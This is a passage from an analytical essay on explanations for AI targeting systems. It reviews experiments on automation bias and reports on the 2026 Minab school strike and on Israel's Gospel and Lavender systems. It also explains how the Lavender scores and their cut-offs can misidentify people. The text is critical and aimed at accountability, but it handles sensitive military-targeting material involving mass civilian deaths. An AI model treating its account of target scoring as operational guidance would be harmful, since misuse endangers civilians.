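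The averages hid two effects that cancelled out. Explanations tended to make people accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In a yes-or-no task, the accuracy of person and AI together is

$$A = q\,a + (1-q)\,r$$

where $q$ is the AI's accuracy, $a$ is the share of its right recommendations that people accept, and $r$ is the share of its wrong ones that they reject. With 50 reviews and an accuracy of 84%, the AI is right 42 times and wrong 8 times. If an explanation persuades someone to accept one more right recommendation and one more wrong one, $A$ stays the same. But $a$ has risen by only 2.4 percentage points, while $r$ has fallen by 12.5.

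That trade-off is much worse in targeting when most flags are wrong. In the district with 585 flagged buildings, 495 were civilian. An explanation that led analysts to accept an extra 5% of all flags would add four or five military buildings to the strike list and about 25 civilian ones.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, highlighting the evidence for its answer improved accuracy by about 5%. Most people could spot those errors without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that seeing such obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on the AI less.

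The study also tested software that highlighted evidence for the other answer as well when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in the doubtful cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding the right one. They still liked the help when a person had chosen the highlights. On the beer reviews, 70% of them called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. Military officers could likewise give a new explanation tool good ratings even if it did not help them catch more errors.

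### A hundred experiments together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare different tasks, they used a measure called Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average score of the team} - \text{average score of the better partner alone}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

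On average, people and AI together did somewhat worse than the better of the two would have done alone (−0.23), but better than people alone (0.64). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered far more. When people were better, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used AI with 73% accuracy for two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%. This is probably because people who know a subject also know when to overrule the machine.

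If that holds for targeting, an analyst who can recognise a rocket launcher unaided will catch more of a classifier's errors than one who can't, with or without a heat map. Errors in a score that rates a man's phone records would be harder to catch, since few people could judge those records unaided.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, isolated the effect of explanations by comparing people who saw AI advice with people who saw the same kind of advice plus an explanation. Among 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, which would be about half a percentage point on Bansal's beer reviews. This may be an overestimate, because the gain was 0.28 in the experiments with the most serious risk of bias but only 0.05 in the most careful ones, where it was no longer statistically significant. The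 effects of feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples did not differ significantly.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think these averages are too pessimistic because most experiments gave people no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 studies in Vaccaro's analysis had conditions in which participants found out the right answers. When Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data, $g$ was −0.31 when people got explanations without this feedback and 0.30 when they got both.

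The second estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.48, and none of the studies tested the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants. In Bansal's experiment, participants got feedback after each review and outperformed the AI, as Berger and colleagues would expect. But those who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only a confidence score, so feedback may be the main reason they outperformed the AI.

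### Deciding before seeing the answer

A different remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of slowing people down in a 2021 experiment where 199 online participants chose healthier ingredients for meals. Those who were slowed down accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw ordinary explanations. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, which is another reason not to judge a system by how much its users like it.

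Romeo and Conti reached a similar conclusion in their review. According to the summary in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the most effective designs make people check the output independently, while explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

Current targeting software tends to show analysts the machine's assessment before they have made their own. In Maven Smart System, the yellow boxes appear along with the picture. Hiding them until the analyst has looked would be technically simple, but it would lose much of the speed that armies buy the software for. A unit could still hide them for a random sample of images, or for every building on a strike list, where a mistake would do the most harm.

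### Identifying aircraft under time pressure

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), did not involve explanations. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether pictures showed their own side's aircraft or an enemy's. After five practice pictures, they judged ten more with parts of the aircraft obscured, and had 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which they were told was either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

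People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after advice from an AI about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with somewhat more and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

That may be so, but the experiment counted a change of answer the same way whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants had also got only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right on average, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an algorithm that has supposedly passed extensive tests. People changed their answers three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

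Horowitz and Kahn's later work with Samotin casts doubt on their argument that ordinary adults could stand in for military operators on such a simple task. In May 2025, the three researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjustments for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

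Kahn and colleagues think military training is the likely reason but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers at a selective American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries and had taken the test three years earlier.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, whereas the comparison group treated the two almost alike. Giving weight to testing is sensible when the description is true, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. A supplier's unfounded assurance could therefore mislead people who have learned to take testing seriously.

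Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is weak evidence of how much the cadets distrusted AI. The number of trials counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, and keeping an answer the AI has confirmed is not a rejection.

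Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. However, the participants were cadets, not serving officers, and they saw no explanations. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, such as overlooking a school that the software never marked. Almost no public research has tested whether explanations help working officers or intelligence analysts catch wrong target labels.

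### Wood's dog handler

The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks armed forces expect too much of explanations. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), he argues that people who use a system in combat need to predict when it will work and when it will fail, and that they can learn this without knowing why. He compares the system to a combat dog. A handler can't read the dog's mind, but knows from training with it when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist might be better at explaining dogs in general but worse than the handler at predicting what this one will do.

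Wood thinks soldiers learn how a system usually behaves by working with it, and that a written explanation can't replace that experience. The same is true of Wood's dog, Buddy, who has six recognisable ways of sniffing. Wood could tell a stranger that Buddy sniffs "faster and more frantic" when there is food nearby, but the stranger wouldn't know how Buddy normally sniffs.

Wood also thinks explanations could do harm. Short ones leave out factors that matter, and long ones take time that soldiers don't have. He cites a picture of a dog whose heat map supporting "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as its heat map supporting "transverse flute". Worse, commanders might assume anybody can operate a system that provides explanations, and cut back on training. Wood would still give explanations to the engineers who design and repair these systems, which fits the record of explanations in exposing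 faults during testing.

Wood's main historical example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. He attributes this to poor teamwork between people and machines, including overconfidence in the ship's combat system. Kahn and colleagues use the same event as an example of algorithm aversion, because the system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. Overconfidence in the system is therefore a poor description of what went wrong, but the finding supports Wood's broader point. The crew had the right information and misread it under stress, and explaining how the software worked would probably not have helped.

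Wood writes mainly about autonomous weapons, and the comparison with a dog handler is less convincing for software that proposes targets. A handler sees when the dog bites the wrong man, but an analyst who approves a flagged building may never learn what was inside. Without that feedback, an analyst can work with a classifier for years and become more confident without getting better at predicting its errors. The analyst may also not notice when a supplier replaces the model, though a handler would notice a different dog. Experience with the old model may not apply to the new one.

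Unforeseen situations are a harder problem for Wood's view. He concedes that even a well-trained system may behave unpredictably in them, and he relies on the handler to recognise when this is likely. But a situation that is new to a classifier can look ordinary to a person. The radar classifiers in Shaya's tests, for example, got most vehicles wrong once the scenery changed to factories, towns and woods. An analyst who had used one for a year over open ground would have seen it succeed almost every time, and would have no obvious reason to doubt its label for a lorry parked beside a factory.

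The analyst could predict that failure only by knowing that the classifier relies on the ground around the vehicle. This explains the classifier's general behaviour instead of a single result. Engineers can discover it in testing and teach it to analysts, who then know which situations count as new. The DARPA team's finding about better mental models supports this approach. So does an experiment by Rieger and colleagues, cited by Berger and colleagues, in which explaining an AI system's weaknesses improved people's performance with it. Wood is probably right that most explanations of individual results belong with engineers, but soldiers need some of what the engineers learn from them.

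A heat map for a single image could also warn of a mistake, for example by highlighting the tarmac instead of the lorry. No one knows whether an officer with only a few seconds to look at it would notice.

### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

Experiments with students and online workers can show that an effect exists. Bansal's participants could read the whole review and earn money for being right, but they still tended to accept more wrong answers from the AI when it gave explanations. There is no obvious reason why a tired analyst using a heat map would be immune to this effect. Being a professional may not be enough protection, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant.

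These experiments can't show how large the effect would be in a targeting cell, partly because the machine may be wrong more or less often there. Bansal's AI erred on 16% of reviews and 35% of logic questions, while the share of a classifier's flags that are wrong can vary greatly from one district to another. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If so, improving a classifier could make analysts worse at catching its remaining errors.

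Laboratory studies may also miss the main benefit of an explanation. An analyst who learns what the machine based its flag on can look for other evidence or ask a colleague who knows the town. Study participants usually can't do either, because they have only the picture or text in front of them.

Online workers, however, don't have a superior officer waiting for the next target. They spent about 17 seconds on each review, close to the 20 seconds that some checks in Gaza reportedly took, but a wrong answer cost them only part of a bonus. Kahn and colleagues add that standing orders can require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Staff would then make errors even if none of them were biased towards machines, and a survey experiment that tests people one at a time would not reveal this problem.

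Armed forces could measure the effect on their own staff by giving analysts old cases with known answers during exercises, showing explanations for a random half, and counting how many wrong labels the analysts approved in each half. They would need about 180 judgements of wrong labels in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the cadets and the comparison group, or more if the same few analysts made them all.

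## What was explained after the strikes on Minab and in Gaza?

Evidence about how staff handle a targeting system's mistakes in war usually emerges only after a strike goes wrong. Since the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, journalists have pieced together a fairly detailed account of how a false entry stayed in a target database, though most of it rests on unnamed sources. In Gaza the dispute is about how Israeli software scored people, so how the model works internally matters much more than it does in the Minab case.

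### The strike and the dead

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a walled compound in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz. The compound contained the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The fullest reconstruction is the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Saturday is a school day in Iran, and hundreds of pupils were probably inside the school when news came that bombs were falling on Tehran. Teachers phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving.

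A preliminary US assessment found that the United States was "likely" responsible and may have hit the school in Minab by mistake, according to CBS News' *House Democrats file articles of impeachment against Hegseth* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission later attributed the strike to two US cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

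The death tolls differ depending on who did the counting and how:

| Who gives the figure | Killed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in Minab, on the day | at least 108 | Bodies at the hospital, which they thought an undercount |
| Iranian state media | about 150, later 168 | No public list of names |
| Airwars, a research group in London | 157 to 168 | 157 people identified by name, 123 of them children |
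| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | Includes 123 children |
| Members of Congress | at least 175 | Press reports |

The Associated Press got the doctors' estimate from a Minab resident. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes a higher total to Iranian state media, 168 children and 14 teachers. That is hard to reconcile with the other reports, in which 168 is the total for children and adults together. Airwars spent months checking identities in public sources, so its 157 names are the most reliable minimum. The UN mission's figures match Airwars' exactly, so the two counts may not be independent.

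### An entry that nobody corrected

The school stood on land that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 showed one compound, but images from 2016 showed a fence and a separate entrance for the school. A playground and sports markings also appeared, according to Chennamkulath (2026) in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The main US target database still listed the site as a Guard facility.

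The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one American intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but with a digital tool that had no link to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several more times and never updated the entry. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press much the same, and added that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

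The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. Newer imagery alone might not have saved the school, because if the fence was there by 2016, it should have been visible in a picture from 2019. Reviewers with that picture could have seen that the site had changed, unless they assumed the label "Guard facility" was correct and looked only for reasons to keep it.

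According to The New Arab's summary of a July CNN report, three unnamed sources said that officials had also ignored repeated alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". One source added that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the school, but this finding never reached the database either. It is not publicly known whether the platform with the alerts was Maven Smart System, or whether the officer who approved the strike ever saw them.

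Other safeguards had weakened. A 2022 Pentagon strategy called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that staff cuts had stopped its work updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that forces must not strike. He said people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date.

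American doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether anyone requested vetting for the school.

### The unpublished inquiry

One of CNN's sources said officials understood within days how the mistake in Minab had happened. Reuters reported on 5 March that investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. A formal investigation began that month, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

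They reportedly submitted their findings in April. In July, 25 senators sent a letter demanding the full report, an unclassified version and a plan to prevent similar errors. The letter is reproduced in *Hickenlooper, Colleagues Demand Pentagon Release Investigation of Deadly Iran School Strike*, from the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper. Around the same time, defence secretary Pete Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". President Trump told reporters he had not read it and did not think the United States had carried out the attack.

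The Yeshiva World reported in *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) that by September Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, though the military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility. In October, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had announced no release date by 23 October, and no release had been reported by early December.

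Secrecy does not fully explain such a long delay. When a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and describe its operations. An inquiry into Minab has to cover more databases and people, but a public statement about whose missile hit the school could come before the inquiry ends.

### How much did AI contribute?

In the weeks after the strike, many critics blamed AI, partly because of reports that US forces used Claude through Maven. Albergotti (2026) challenged this in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an exclusive for the news site Semafor. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that the people who compile target lists were at fault. The base was a fixed target of the kind planners choose long in advance, whereas the military mostly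 uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Human analysts had missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database.

Albergotti went further and argued that AI would probably not have made this error, because software can compare thousands of images and search public records. Even an internet search turned up the school. But CNN's account weakens this argument. An analyst had detected the changes, and apparently so had a surveillance tool, but neither finding reached the target database. A third system with no link to that database would have failed in the same way.

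Bloomberg published a more detailed investigation in September, based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to Chennamkulath's summary, they described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. EconoTimes adds that Maven used the old record and included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. The sources said that some Central Command staff trusted these recommendations too much, and that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack.

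These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources explained how a school came to be listed as a military site, a mistake involving people and databases. Bloomberg's sources also explained why nobody caught the false entry before the missiles were launched, and the software and the pace it allowed seem to have contributed to that failure. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that person could still have trusted the recommendation too much.

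Albergotti's conclusion that blaming AI had "turned out to be wrong" was therefore premature, but it is still the better account of where the error began. No published evidence suggests that a classifier mistook the school for a barracks, and no one has shown that Claude contributed to this recommendation.

The remaining disagreement is about cause. Staff working from paper lists, with hours for each batch, might have found the school, or they might have copied the same false entry from the same database. But speed makes such errors more dangerous whatever their source. If 1% of database entries are wrong, a cell that produces 50 targets in a day will probably include no more than one or two wrong entries, while a system that proposes 1,000 will include about ten, unless someone checks.

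Only internal records could show how much time reviewers had for this site and what they saw on screen. All the testimony about overconfidence comes from unnamed people describing a report that nobody outside the government can read, and some of them may prefer to blame software or colleagues.

### What people asked about Minab

In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school and whether a person had verified the target. The Office of Congressman Jason Crow published their letter in *Crow, 120 Members Demand Answers on School Strike in Iran* (2026). The table below lists the main questions from that letter and the senators' letter, along with the gaps that the Associated Press found, and matches each to the kind of explanation that could answer it.

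| Question | Who raised it | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did US forces strike the school? | House Democrats | Disclosure of strike records |
| What was the intended target, and why attack it? | House Democrats | Provenance of the "Guard facility" label, and the commander's own reasons |
| Did Maven or other AI identify the school as a target? | House Democrats | Procedure, from the platform's logs; explaining the model could add why the site ranked where it did |
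| Did a person verify it? | House Democrats | Procedure |
| What civilian harm did planners expect, and what did they do to prevent it? | House Democrats | Procedure |
| Why did a known change not reach the target database? | Senators | Provenance |
| Were the checks on targets adequate? | Senators | Procedure |
| How many munitions hit the school? | Associated Press | Disclosure |
| Who died? | Associated Press | Disclosure by Iran as well as independent identification |

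Every answer depends on some disclosure. The table lists only "disclosure" where a government probably already has the answer and just has to release it.

Explaining a model appears only once, and even there it would add little. If Maven took the site from a database entry, there may have been no image from which to make a heat map. Even a faithful explanation of the recommendation might only have repeated the error, "recorded as a Guard facility". The record's provenance, including its date and a note that staff had not confirmed it for years, would have been far more useful. But even that might not have been enough, if CNN's sources are right that staff had such warnings and ignored them.

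The families' questions are mostly missing from the public record. Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war, and people in Minab told the Associated Press that families feared punishment for speaking out. One man found two burned bodies that he believed were his young relatives, but he could not be sure. The National Iranian American Council (2026), an advocacy group, says the families are still being denied basic answers. One of the most basic questions is who is buried in which grave, and American investigators cannot answer it alone.

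### Gospel and Lavender

The public learned about the Israeli systems mainly from Yuval Abraham, a journalist at +972 Magazine, which is run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. *A Mass Assassination Factory*, published in November 2023, drew on seven current and former Israeli intelligence members. It described Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. According to the former military chief Aviv Kochavi, the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but during the fighting of May 2021 the system produced 100 a day. One source compared the work to a factory in which superiors judged staff by the number of targets they generated.

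The Israeli military has publicly described Gospel as a tool that gives recommendations to a human researcher. It said the goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. A complete match could mean that the machine has become as good as an independent analyst, or that a rushed analyst agrees with everything it recommends. The match rate alone can't distinguish the two.

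Abraham's *'Lavender'* (April 2024) relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. They said the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, the system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

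Lavender compared mass-surveillance data on residents with data on known militants. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described such a machine and signs that someone might be a militant, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often.

The officers said the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found 90% of them correct. Analysts then spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. They did not have to find out why Lavender had listed him or look at the raw intelligence. Another system alerted them when a marked man entered his family home, and many of the strikes hit people there.

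The Israeli military denied the central claim, telling the Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and complied with further military restrictions.

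The two accounts are compatible on some points, since a database can contain scores and people can skip an examination that written directives require. But they contradict each other on whether software predicts who is a militant. The Guardian also published the officers' claims, but it relied on the same interviews, so its report is not independent confirmation. A 2023 talk by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, which the Guardian also reported, is better support. The officer described using machine learning in 2021 to find Hamas commanders, starting from members the unit already knew. The talk makes a blanket denial of such prediction hard to accept, though it does not prove that Lavender was the tool used.

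### What a score can mean

The reported error rate was 10%. If the sample contained 300 names, the true rate was probably between about 7% and 14%, which would mean between 2,600 and 5,100 errors among the 37,000 people marked. A 20-second check that mostly establishes sex cannot remove any of the wrongly marked men. At 20 seconds each, one person working eight hours a day could check the whole list in 26 days.

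The rate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. According to Abraham, they checked for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers as well as fighters. A source who had worked with the military's data scientists said the training data for "Hamas operative" included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they could have counted a civilian official as a correct identification.

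Officers could lower the score needed to mark someone, and sources said the number of targets rose or fell as this cut-off changed. A lower cut-off brings in people who less closely resemble known militants, so an error rate measured at one cut-off is not valid at another.

Even a well-built system of this kind has a deeper difficulty. Human Rights Watch concluded in 2024 that Lavender appears to use positive-unlabelled learning, a method for data in which some members of a group are known and everyone else is unlabelled. The training data contain no list of confirmed civilians. Such a system learns to estimate who is likely to be on the known list, and that depends on two things:

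$$P(\text{known}\mid x)=P(\text{known}\mid \text{member},x)\times P(\text{member}\mid x)$$

Here $x$ stands for a person's recorded habits, and the equation assumes that everyone on the known list is a member. The last term is the one that matters, and the score tracks it only if the intelligence service is equally likely to have identified a member whatever their habits.

Suppose two men each have a 20% chance of being members, given their habits. The first uses his phone constantly, and the service has identified half of the members with similar habits. The second rarely uses his, and the service has identified only a tenth of the members with habits like his. The first man would score 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the second 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The first man's score is five times as high because he is easier to observe.

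War also changes what the inputs indicate. Suppose that in peacetime 40% of fighters and 5% of other people change address often, so frequent moves are eight times as common among fighters. After evacuation orders, 85% of fighters and 80% of everyone else might have moved. Moving would then barely distinguish fighters from other people, but a model trained on peacetime data would still raise a person's score for it.

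An explanation of the model could reveal this kind of fault. If a feature attribution showed that a man's moves accounted for much of his score, an analyst would have good reason to reject the score. At Minab, though, there was probably no comparable fault to find inside a model.

Someone would still have to check the data to find other errors. Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes marked people who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

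### What has emerged since

Later reporting has revealed more about procedure than about how Lavender works. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day but said its forces had acted lawfully.

The New York Times also described a crude model for estimating how many civilians were in a building, based largely on phone use in the surrounding area. Abraham had given an example of the same approach, in which the software counted a house with ten residents as containing five if half of the neighbourhood's residents had left. But families usually leave or stay together, so the house was more likely to contain ten people or none, or more than ten if relatives had moved in.

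In August 2025, +972 Magazine, its Hebrew partner Local Call and the Guardian reported on a classified Israeli database of named militants. As of May that year, it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry had counted some 53,000 deaths. The military called the figures incorrect. They suggest that the military has name-by-name records it could use to test Lavender's earlier scores. They are not enough to calculate Lavender's error rate, because many of the dead were never its targets and some fighters may be missing from the list.

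Journalists and human rights researchers have asked most of the detailed questions about Lavender in public. Relatives of the dead start from a narrower one, why someone bombed their house, and the answer runs through nearly all the others:

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the software score people, or only cross-reference records about them? | Disclosure |
| Why did this man get a high score? | Explaining the model |
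| Were the phone, the name and the messages really his? | Provenance |
| Whom did the training data count as a Hamas operative? | Provenance of the labels |
| How often was the system wrong at the cut-off in use? | Disclosure of the sample check, and a new check by outsiders |
| Who set the cut-off, and what did analysts have to verify? | Procedure |
| Why strike him at home, and how many relatives did planners expect to kill? | Procedure, and the commander's own reasons |

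The Minab table has no equally important counterpart to the second question. Suppose the cut-off was 80 and a counterfactual explanation showed that a man who scored 84 would have scored 71 if he had not been in one WhatsApp group. His brother might know that residents of their building used the group to share a generator between flats. No engineer could have learned that from the model, and the brother could not have known it mattered unless someone had told him what the score was based on.

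## What must an explanation show before anyone can be held responsible?

If a man's brother received a full account of how Lavender gave the man a score of 84, he still would not know whether the army had good reason to bomb the man's home or who would answer for the decision. People use the word "explanation" for all three, so a government can provide one and appear to have provided the others.

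### Cause, justification and answer

A causal account traces the events that produced a result. For the school in Minab, it would run from an out-of-date database entry, through Maven's recommendations, to the missiles. Even a complete causal account could show that nobody had a good reason to attack.

To justify the decision, the commander would have to show that the information available at the time made the building a military objective, and that staff had done enough to verify it. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a similar distinction between explanation and justification for models. An explanation describes how a system arrived at a prediction, and a justification gives people reasons to believe it.

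An answer has to come from a person or institution that others can blame, punish or require to make amends. Part of that answer can come before anyone knows the causes. After a US aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, President Obama phoned the organisation within days to express regret, long before the military finished its inquiry.

Sometimes even the causal account is missing. A US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

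### What courts want to know

A group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard studied when American law makes people explain their decisions. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) reports that the occasions vary widely, but what the explanation must contain varies much less. Courts generally want to know what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing one of them would have changed the result, or why two similar cases came out differently.

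People can often find this out without understanding the network, just as a witness can explain a decision without describing their brain signals. To find out whether a lender's software uses race, an investigator can change only the race in an application and run it again. An investigator could also delete an old database entry for a site and see whether the targeting software still recommends the site. If the recommendation disappears, the entry made the difference. The entry may have contributed even if the recommendation remains, as in the example of the radar dish and the launcher.

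The Harvard group wrote before much of the evidence against post-hoc explanations appeared, but most of that criticism doesn't apply to this test because it runs the model itself. The test requires the original input and software version. A doctor can usually explain a diagnosis months later without having planned to, but engineers have to design an AI system to keep the information a later explanation will need. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that when information is missing from a civil case, a court may draw conclusions against the party that could have supplied it.

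### Why this building and not that one?

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on a review of research in philosophy and psychology which found that everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning they say why one thing happened instead of another. Explaining a contrast requires finding a cause that was present in one case and absent in the other.

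Suppose a system recommends any site with a score of 0.60 or more and scores two warehouses like this:

| | Lorries outside | Tall aerial | Entry in a military database | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse A | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Warehouse B | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.55 |

The database entry explains why the system recommended warehouse A but not warehouse B. A feature attribution for A would rank the lorries first, but B has lorries too, so they can't explain the difference. An investigator who knows that the entry led to the recommendation can ask who made it and when.

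The choice of contrast also determines how much an official has to admit. If someone asks why the missiles hit the school in Minab and not a house across town, the official can truthfully reply that the database listed the school as part of a military base. If they ask why the school was still on the list when another building that had changed use was not, the official has to explain why nobody corrected the entry. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that whoever gives an explanation can choose one that discourages people from challenging the decision, and they want systems to keep records that let people contest it. Investigators should therefore choose the contrast themselves.

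### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

A criminal court has to establish what a particular person knew and intended. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilian objects. An honest mistake about what a target was can be a defence. Prosecutors therefore need evidence of what the accused saw on screen, read in messages and said to colleagues. They will rarely need to examine the model's internal workings, because these were not part of what the accused knew or intended when approving the strike.

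Failing to take precautions breaches international humanitarian law, but it is not a separate crime under the Rome Statute. Rona (2026), who helped draft the document that defines the elements of crimes for the International Criminal Court (ICC), writes in *The Iranian School Strike* that the drafters deliberately left it out because they thought the standards too vague. The ICC has no jurisdiction over the Minab strike because neither Iran nor the United States is a party to the statute, but lawyers still use the court's definitions to judge it.

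Legal analyses of the US strike on the Minab school disagree about intent. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* concludes that an error caused by stale database entries falls well short of an intentional attack on civilians. Perez (2026), in *AI, international law, and the Minab test*, thinks the strike was not a war crime because the attackers lacked the required intent. Marta Bo argues nearly the opposite in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She argues that the failure to verify the target was so obvious, and its result so foreseeable, that the people responsible could hardly deny that they intended the attack or consciously accepted the risk.

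What an explanation must show depends largely on whether recklessness is enough to hold someone responsible. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Galić case that someone who recklessly attacks civilians does so wilfully, according to *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026). The US military generally reads "willfully" more narrowly, as meaning deliberately. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission said the failure to verify "went beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026).

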